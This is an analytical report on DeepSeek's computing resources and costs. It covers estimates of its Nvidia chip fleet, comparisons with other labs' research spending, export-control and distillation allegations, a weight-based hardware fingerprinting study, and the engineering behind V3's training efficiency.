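heise online's *DeepSeek*, a report by a German technology news site, gives the full breakdown: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The $1.6 billion therefore covers servers for 60,000 chips, or about $27,000 per chip, and excludes salaries. The $944 million for operating the clusters comes to another $16,000 per chip. Running a chip for one year could hardly cost more than half its purchase price, so this figure must cover several years.

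Patel and colleagues were sure that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, a lower number but the one they were most confident in. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone would cost $600 million at $30,000 each.

The H20s are the least certain part of the count. They make up 30,000 of the 50,000 Hopper chips, but Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" of them, so some may not have arrived by January 2025. The H20 is also a poor chip for training. At RAND's ratio of 6.7 to one, 30,000 H20s are worth about 4,500 H100s. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. By these ratios, all 60,000 chips are worth roughly 28,000 H100s.

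People who repeated the number 50,000 often lost these distinctions. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise online thought he might have misunderstood the mixed Hopper count. Interconnects gave a range of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips and attributed the upper end to Patel, but 50,000 A100s can do only about a third as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s.

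SemiAnalysis published its totals without most of the evidence behind them. It didn't name sellers, cite delivery records or give prices for each type of chip, and it didn't estimate how DeepSeek and High-Flyer divided the machines. For details, it referred readers to the Accelerator Model, a data product it sells. A firm that sells such data has good reason to get its numbers right, but it also benefits from publishing a confident number when demand for one is high.

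Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also argued that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of its original paper because the figure would reveal more chips than its public account suggested. The figure DeepSeek later published was only about a twentieth of V3's. This doesn't affect SemiAnalysis's chip count, which came from other evidence, but it suggests that they were too quick to infer a large hidden fleet from the omission.

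### Could High-Flyer have paid for it?

Glenn Luk, who writes about the Chinese economy, objected to the estimate, pointing out that SemiAnalysis's table contained addition errors. He also doubted that High-Flyer could have bought such a fleet, because a fund of its size could hardly have earned enough in fees to pay for it.

The addition errors suggest that SemiAnalysis produced the table in a hurry, but anyone can correct them. The chip counts behind the totals matter much more, and outsiders cannot check them.

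The objection about fees is stronger because it tests the estimate against outside information. High-Flyer reportedly managed about $8 billion. If it charged investors 2% a year, it would collect $160 million annually and need ten years of fees to reach the estimated $1.6 billion, before paying any staff. Funds like High-Flyer usually also keep part of their investors' profits. With a 20% share, it would earn another $320 million in a year when the investments rose 20%. On these invented but ordinary terms, High-Flyer would have needed more than three very good years to pay for the fleet. Its only large purchases on record, two data centres, cost about a ninth of the estimate.

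Later evidence weakens this objection without removing it. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion), more than any other investor, according to *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (界面新闻, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. So by mid-2026 Liang could raise almost twice the disputed sum, but this doesn't show that he or High-Flyer had that much to spend on chips before 2025.

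### What Liang told investors

The best later evidence on the fleet is a leaked transcript of a meeting in May 2026, at which Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours. The transcript spread online in July. In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, a report for China's National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026) wrote that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the content as genuine. A copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Bloomberg had not verified it either, according to Fortune (2026).

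Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had built all of its clusters itself. If so, DeepSeek or High-Flyer paid the hardware purchase costs included in the broader spending estimates.

凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript by the technology desk of the Chinese site Phoenix, puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s or H800s. The fleet SemiAnalysis estimated for 16 months earlier was equivalent to about 28,000 by the calculation above. SemiAnalysis may have counted too many chips, or some of them may have belonged to High-Flyer and stayed there. Liang also had reasons to give a low number, since he was asking for money to buy computing power and his company was under suspicion over export controls. Still, the two figures are fairly close, and both are about ten times the 2,048 chips that trained V3.

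DeepSeek's publications account for only a small part of such a fleet. In February 2025 the company published figures for serving R1 to customers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports them as revenue of $562,027 a day and a profit margin of 545%. The revenue was theoretical, because many people used DeepSeek's models free or at lower prices, but the figures imply costs of about $87,000 a day. At $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for roughly 1,800 chips. Adding V3's cluster brings the number of chips with a known use to fewer than 4,000. Research and trading could have occupied the rest, but companies rarely publish how much computing they use for either.

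### How much computing goes into research

Other companies' accounts give some idea of how much research compute goes into developing a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison, covering OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). For each company, it estimates the cost of the final training runs for released models and divides that by the company's spending on R&D compute. MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose this spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

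| Company | Period of spending | Compute spending on R&D | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are approximate. The Chinese companies' total spending comes from official documents, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from model sizes, assuming rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a wide range of utilisation. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed total covers computing it bought from others but not hardware it owned, so its true share may be lower.

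OpenAI's total is less certain than the other two because it comes from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI added a reported $3 billion for training to its own estimate of $2 billion for research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply total research and training costs of $26 million to $61 million for the two models. That is somewhat more than the multiple in Interconnects implies and far less than $1.6 billion. The yearly totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are probably a better guide to the cost of running a company like DeepSeek. They are closer to Interconnects' estimate that DeepSeek's computing cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year than to a budget of $6 million.

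SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's fleet implies a lower share than these. Even without the H20s and A100s, the fleet's 20,000 H100s and H800s could supply 175 million GPU-hours in a year. V3 and R1 used 2.94 million, or 1.7%. To reach even 10%, DeepSeek's released models would have needed six times as much computing in total as those two used. Either DeepSeek spent an unusually large share of its computing on research, or the chips arrived late, sat idle or were used mostly by High-Flyer, or there were fewer of them than SemiAnalysis estimated.

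DeepSeek might have needed less research than OpenAI because it was following other companies. A follower already knows which ideas work, so it can skip many experiments, and it can train on the leaders' outputs. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in two followers. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as expected, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. They drew no firm conclusion because they had data on only three companies, with wide margins of error.

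### Like with like

Comparisons between DeepSeek and American companies often set the cost of a single training run against a much broader measure of spending. The $5.576 million for V3's final training run is about a nine-hundredth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024. The opposite mistake makes DeepSeek look wasteful, because its $1.6 billion fleet cost at least 20 times as much as the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4o probably did.

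The fairest comparison for V3 is with other final training runs, all at the same rent.

| Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Meta's Llama 3 405B | 30.8 million | $62 million | Disclosed by Meta, cited by Interconnects |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 8–41 million | $16–82 million | Epoch AI's range for training compute, at V3's training speed |
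| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million | $170–790 million | Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size and duration |

Llama 3 405B's final training run cost about 11 times as much as V3's, and GPT-4o's probably cost three to 15 times as much. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which gives a similar ratio. These are large savings, but GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and training methods had improved by then. GPT-4.5, however, came out two months after V3, and its final run cost at least 30 times as much as V3's.

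Comparing fleets is harder because OpenAI rented its chips in 2024. It spent about $6.8 billion that year on research, training and serving customers. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent nearly 400,000 H100s for the whole year, about 14 times SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's fleet. Liang gave investors a similar ratio in 2026, saying DeepSeek was trying to catch up with the Americans using a twentieth of their computing power.

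DeepSeek has become less short of money since then. After the leak in July 2026, it suspended talks on further funding, partly because Liang was frustrated with the online reports, according to Fortune. By October it had raised nearly $16 billion more from Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The two rounds total about $23 billion. By comparison, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

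Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round. He estimated that training one that large would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950 chips, not counting research.

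## Chips and model outputs that outside observers could not count

The GB300, which Liang cited when describing what DeepSeek lacked, belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires an American licence. Yet in November 2026 an analysis of DeepSeek's published weights found signs that the company had used Blackwell chips for its V4 models, released that April.

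Sales figures and licence records omit chips that reached China in breach of export rules and chips that a Chinese company used lawfully in another country. They also omit the outputs of other companies' models, which a developer can use as training data. An observer who overlooks these inputs will credit the developer's methods with capability that came from the inputs.

### The allegations of 2025

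In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have got round American export controls to obtain them.

The committee's chip count came from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025). So it is the same estimate of the fleet DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and the two companies could have bought most of those chips lawfully. The only chips DeepSeek could never have imported legally were the 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total. To find out more, the committee asked Nvidia to name every customer in 11 Asian countries who had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020, CTech reported.

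Others soon dropped the hedges. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, summarised the report as claiming that DeepSeek was using advanced chips in violation of the rules. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing the April report as his source (House Select Committee on China, 2026). On chip numbers, these documents all rely on a single SemiAnalysis estimate, so they do not confirm it independently, and SemiAnalysis published little of the evidence for it.

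In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had tried to evade the export controls and was seeking to use American chips in Southeast Asia remotely. The official would not say whether the evasion had succeeded. In the same story, which NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carries in full, three people familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. In February 2025, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

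DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". This does not necessarily contradict the three sources, who were talking about the chips DeepSeek had rather than the ones it used. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and kept a smaller stock of H100s for research.

Whether DeepSeek had the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis estimated matters little for V3's final run, which would have taken about as many hours on H100s as on H800s. It could matter a great deal for research, because those H100s would have supplied about a third of DeepSeek's total computing power.

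Moolenaar's letter also quotes internal Nvidia records about technical help that Nvidia's staff gave DeepSeek. The records include the sentence "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", which appears word for word in the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Whoever wrote the Nvidia record was probably copying DeepSeek, so the sentence is probably not independent support for the claim that V3 was trained on H800s. Moolenaar also complains in the letter that Nvidia's help let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of H800s. The committee had therefore accepted DeepSeek's account of the hardware used for V3, while continuing to say that the company ran on restricted chips.

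In April 2025, researchers at the University of Virginia found no technical evidence of evasion, but they explained that this was weak reassurance because it was very hard to tell from a finished model which chips were used to train it. They called this a gap in American capability that made the controls harder to enforce.

### Traces of the chip in a model's weights

Will DePue's study for Unemployment Labs, published on 12 November 2026, partly filled that gap. It relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training, which then adjusts them step by step. A program computes these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed, used with the same settings on the same kind of chip, produces the same numbers in the same places.

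Many processor cores share the work, so the position of each number depends on how many cores the chip has. In a simplified case where each core supplies one number per round, position 140 in the model gets the eighth core's second number on a Hopper chip with 132 cores, but core 140's first number on a Blackwell chip with 148 cores. The two chips therefore fill the model differently even from the same seed.

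Training changes a model's starting values but doesn't erase them. DePue computed the starting values for a great many combinations of seed and hardware layout and looked for the combination that still correlated with the published weights. Even a tiny correlation can be convincing because a model has so many weights. Two unrelated lists of *n* numbers typically correlate by about 1/√*n* by chance. For 100 million weights that is 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.005 would be 50 standard deviations (sigma) above zero.

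Searching roughly 6 trillion combinations also produces lucky matches, and DePue allowed for them. The best of *N* random tries should reach about √(2 ln *N*) sigma, or 7.7 for 6 trillion, and DePue gives a figure of about 8. For the six models that matched Blackwell chips, the strongest evidence ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Even the weakest single test that DePue reports reached 20, which is too high for luck to be a serious explanation.

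DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the readings matched the disclosures every time. Twenty-four correct results alone can't rule out an error rate as high as 12%, so the strength of the individual matches is better evidence than the perfect score. In one particularly relevant case, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra gave a reading of 152 cores, the number in the GB200 chip that Nvidia says it used in one phase of training. For DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DePue also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

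| Developer | Last model that matches Hopper | First that matches Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell chips for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

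The table leaves out two Moonshot models. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training. Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period but has a small part that matches a Blackwell chip. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The search found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained on other kinds of chips. These results make it less likely that the method simply finds Blackwell in any recent Chinese model.

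### What the fingerprint leaves open

The finding about V3 doesn't settle the 2025 argument over which chips DeepSeek used, because H800s, H100s of the faster module type and H200s all have the same number of cores and leave the same pattern. The result is consistent with Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek used H800s, but also with a run on H100s.

The study shows which chip created V4's starting values, which is a very small part of the work of training. DeepSeek could in principle have created them on one borrowed Blackwell chip and trained the model on something else. That would have been odd, since developers normally start a run on the machines that will carry it out, but DePue presents training on Blackwell as an inference that the evidence supports but does not prove. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, though DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and considered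 them very unlikely for the other five models. Those chips also need an American licence for export to China, so using them would still have meant using restricted hardware.

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the identification depends on one inferred number, the count of threads used in the computation. He also cites TechCrunch's description of Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit under a former OpenAI researcher. That background is a reason for others to repeat the analysis, which they can do because the weights are public. Tom's Hardware, in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, judged the evidence strong and called the use of Blackwell in China, physically or remotely, an open secret in the industry.

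V4's capability probably didn't depend on these Blackwell chips. The kind DePue identified does a little over twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H800, so the 2,000 to 2,500 chips he estimates for V4-Pro could have done roughly the work of 5,000 H800s. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H800s. If so, DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on Hopper chips by using about a quarter of its fleet for two or three months. The Blackwell chips would have left more computing power for research, but outsiders can't see how much DeepSeek gained from that.

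### Rented abroad or diverted to China

A Blackwell fingerprint does not prove that anyone broke the law, because the chip may never have been in China. Importing an advanced Nvidia chip into China without a licence violates American rules. But as Reuters explained, a Chinese company could legally use the same chip remotely in a data centre in an unrestricted country, unless the company was on a trade blacklist or the exporter knew that the work would help develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist in June 2025. Remote access remained largely open until 19 November 2026, when a new rule introduced licences for it.

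DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, worth more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. That is more than four times the total for the five training runs in the table, whose middle estimates add up to about 8,000 chips.

Renting is a less plausible explanation for DeepSeek than for the others because, according to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its clusters itself. If that is true, DeepSeek either owned a cluster outside China or had restricted chips inside the country. But Liang may have spoken loosely, or the transcript may be wrong.

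SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that the restricted chips physically in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records going to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to and China records the country of manufacture, so servers that go through a third country appear only in the Chinese figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but Nanos and colleagues argue from the price that many are not. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too much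 for ordinary ones.

They derive a value of at least $11 billion for 2026 from the trade data. At $70,000 per chip, the price DePue uses, that would buy about 157,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of the lower total. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders can't examine. The firm's earlier count of DeepSeek's fleet had the same weakness, and in both cases the firm sells the underlying data. The estimate also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even if the true total were a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate, it would be many times what the final runs of these five models needed.

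Chips abroad may matter more for the pace of development than for any one model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. By that account, roughly half of Moonshot's speed came from machines that a count of chips in China would have missed. The sources are anonymous and the figure is a forecast, but it is one of the few attempts by anyone close to a Chinese developer to estimate the effect of the uncounted chips.

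### Other models' answers as a borrowed input

A developer can also benefit indirectly from another company's computing. Some of what OpenAI's models learned in expensive training shows up in their answers, so a company that trains on those answers gets part of the benefit without doing the original training. A stronger model can also grade a weaker one's attempts, which supplies the reward that reinforcement learning needs. In both cases the developer's model improves while its operation count stays the same, so an analyst who counts only chips and operations will attribute the improvement to algorithmic efficiency.

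Distillation is common and often legitimate, since companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. In Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025), published nine days after R1's release, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek had done so. The day before, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models.

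By April the charge was more specific. The House committee's report cited OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning outputs from its models. Such outputs would have been valuable because o1, the OpenAI model that R1 came closest to, showed users only summaries of its reasoning.

The University of Virginia researchers also thought distillation was likely, but for a different reason. Training a model to give answers that people like usually requires realistic questions and a lot of paid human judgement, and copying a model that has already had this training is much cheaper. Their argument rests on this incentive, which almost any developer in DeepSeek's position would have. The researchers considered theft of another company's weights unlikely.

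### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek has denied copying other models' answers on purpose but admitted that some copying probably happened by accident. In an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), the company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add such answers in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best material.

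DeepSeek says it used its own models for the later stages. An internal R1 model produced V3's training examples in mathematics, programming and logic. An older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the answers for writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them. This account leaves open what V2.5 had learned from.

Scientific American reported that Nature's referees also raised the matter, and that DeepSeek's researchers told them R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

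DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't search it for text generated by OpenAI's models. A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author introduces in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, lists this lack of disclosure among the study's main faults.

R1-Zero provides better evidence than the denials because it had no worked examples to imitate, while R1 did. If R1's abilities came from borrowed answers, R1-Zero should be much weaker in those abilities.

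| Test | Subject | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General answers, with another model as judge | 24.7 | 87.6 |

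The two models are almost level in mathematics. AIME has 30 questions, so a difference of 1.9 points is less than one question. R1-Zero did better in science. The large differences are in following instructions, giving answers that a judge prefers and editing code. Borrowed answers could have improved all three skills, and the Virginia researchers had the first two in mind, but R1 became famous for other skills.

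This comparison has a flaw. R1-Zero started from a base model trained on web pages that included OpenAI's answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's training data contained a great deal of step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one, and text from other models may have helped it do so. But every developer that collected web pages in 2024 took in the same kind of text, so it is a poor explanation for why DeepSeek did better than most of them.

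DeepSeek's own results also show how much a model can gain from a few thousand readable examples. An intermediate version of R1, trained on such examples but not yet with reinforcement learning, scored 59.0% on AIME. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% over its whole training run, so the examples alone produced about 70% of that gain. DeepSeek says that these examples came from R1-Zero. If it had taken them from o1 instead, it could have skipped R1-Zero and saved $202,000, about 3% of the published cost of V3 and R1.

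Secret distillation therefore can't explain why the published cost was so low. It could have saved DeepSeek much more on experiments and on paying people to write and judge answers, but the published figures don't include those costs.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies made more detailed accusations a year after R1. In a February 2026 memo to the House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had detected new attempts to hide the practice. OpenAI had also traced activity to accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News.

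Later that month, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence.

DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, is less than 1% of the total. Even if each exchange had produced 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the text in V3's pre-training and too little to give a model its general knowledge. But 150,000 exchanges is a substantial amount for post-training, since R1's reinforcement learning used about 146,000 questions in all.

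The kind of requests DeepSeek made may matter more than their number. According to Anthropic, some of them had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provided the reward for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek needed such a grader because R1's training worked best where a program could check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* names tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, as an unsolved problem for the method. An existing strong model from another company can judge answers to those tasks.

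Anthropic argues that much of China's fast AI progress depends on American models, and that people who don't know about distillation wrongly read this progress as proof that export controls have failed. The point about overlooking distillation is sound as a warning about method. But the claim that much of the progress depends on American models needs evidence of how much distillation improved the Chinese models, and Anthropic's counts of exchanges don't provide it. Those figures, published in 2026, also can't show how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 in 2024. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and has long supported the controls.

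Others have treated that older question as settled. Yusuf Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, but that could mean anything from web pages to OpenAI's answers, so the citation doesn't establish the charge. In a memo the same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the narrower claim that distillation lets foreign developers release much cheaper products that seem to match American ones on certain tests, according to ASIS International. If he is right, distillation can mislead people who judge models by test scores as well as people who count chips.

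The best test of how much Chinese developers rely on distillation is what happens when American companies make it harder. The first result came by late November 2026, when Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

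## How DeepSeek got more capability from each unit of computing

Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released with open weights in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained with 2.788 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh as many. DeepSeek tested the base versions of both models, before any post-training, and V3 still scored higher on most of the tests, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

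| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 72.5 | 90.1 |

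The models are almost equal at predicting ordinary text, which is what pre-training directly improves. V3 is far ahead in mathematics, programming and Chinese, partly because DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, much of which was Chinese. V3's efficiency is therefore better measured by ordinary text prediction, where it nearly matched the other model with an eleventh of the GPU-hours.

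The size of the saving also depends on comparing V3 with Llama. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, another open-weights model from 2024, had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, only 2.4 times as many as V3's. V3 was clearly the better model, but a saving of that size would not have shocked people.

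### Fewer operations at the same speed

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. In V3, each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, about an eleventh as many as in Llama. Meta and DeepSeek each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Meta reported 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, against 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V3. Dividing each total by the GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip in both runs. DeepSeek's whole saving in GPU-hours therefore came from needing fewer operations.

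In each of V3's expert layers, a router scores the specialised experts for every token and picks the eight with the highest scores, and one further expert processes every token. If the router keeps picking the same experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustment to each expert's score that affects only which experts are picked. After each training step, it lowered the adjustment slightly for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with this method raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40.2 to 46.3 and lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.3 to 67.2.

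It is unclear how much computing V3's mixture of experts saved. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token, but it would also be a better model than V3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier studies that a mixture of experts reduces computing about twofold. If that holds for V3, more than a fivefold advantage over Llama is still unexplained. DeepSeek's finer division into experts, its training text and its training settings could all have contributed, but the experiments in its report don't separate their effects.

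DeepSeek's other engineering work kept the chips fast enough for the saving to reduce the chip hours needed. V3's 8-bit arithmetic is fast but imprecise, because an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. One unusually large value makes all the numbers that share its scale coarser, and small values then round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave every group of 128 intermediate results its own scale. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test on sums of 4,096 products. Its engineers moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit versions' prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions'.

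Moving data between chips offset much of this gain, so DeepSeek needed a new training schedule to overlap the transfers with calculation. Developers often divide a large model's layers among groups of chips that process each batch of text in sequence, which leaves the later groups waiting for work. DeepSeek fed batches in from both ends of the sequence and scheduled the calculations for one batch to run during the transfers for another. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores for moving data, so about 15% of the cores did no training arithmetic.

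DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one, which gives it more predictions to learn from in the same text. In a test on a model of 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7 and on MATH from 38.6 to 39.8, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Text prediction hardly changed, so the benefit in training was modest and mostly in programming. The extra predictions also let V3 write answers 1.8 times as fast, because between 85% and 90% of them are right.

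### What multi-head latent attention saves

Multi-head latent attention, a technique from V2, saves memory while a model answers but contributed little to the saving in V3's pre-training. With conventional attention, a model with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers in every layer for every token it has read or written. DeepSeek compresses these to 576, 57 times fewer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, a passage of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for running AI models, gives a reduction of up to ten times, but V3's published dimensions support the larger figure.

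A chip with more free memory can serve more users at once, which helps explain DeepSeek's low prices. Those prices are therefore poor evidence that its models were cheap to train. R1 is a partial exception because its reinforcement learning consisted largely of generating answers, which the smaller memory requirement also made cheaper.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Training costs for a given level of performance had been falling for years, so a cheaper model was to be expected by late 2024. The week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was "on-trend at best". He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

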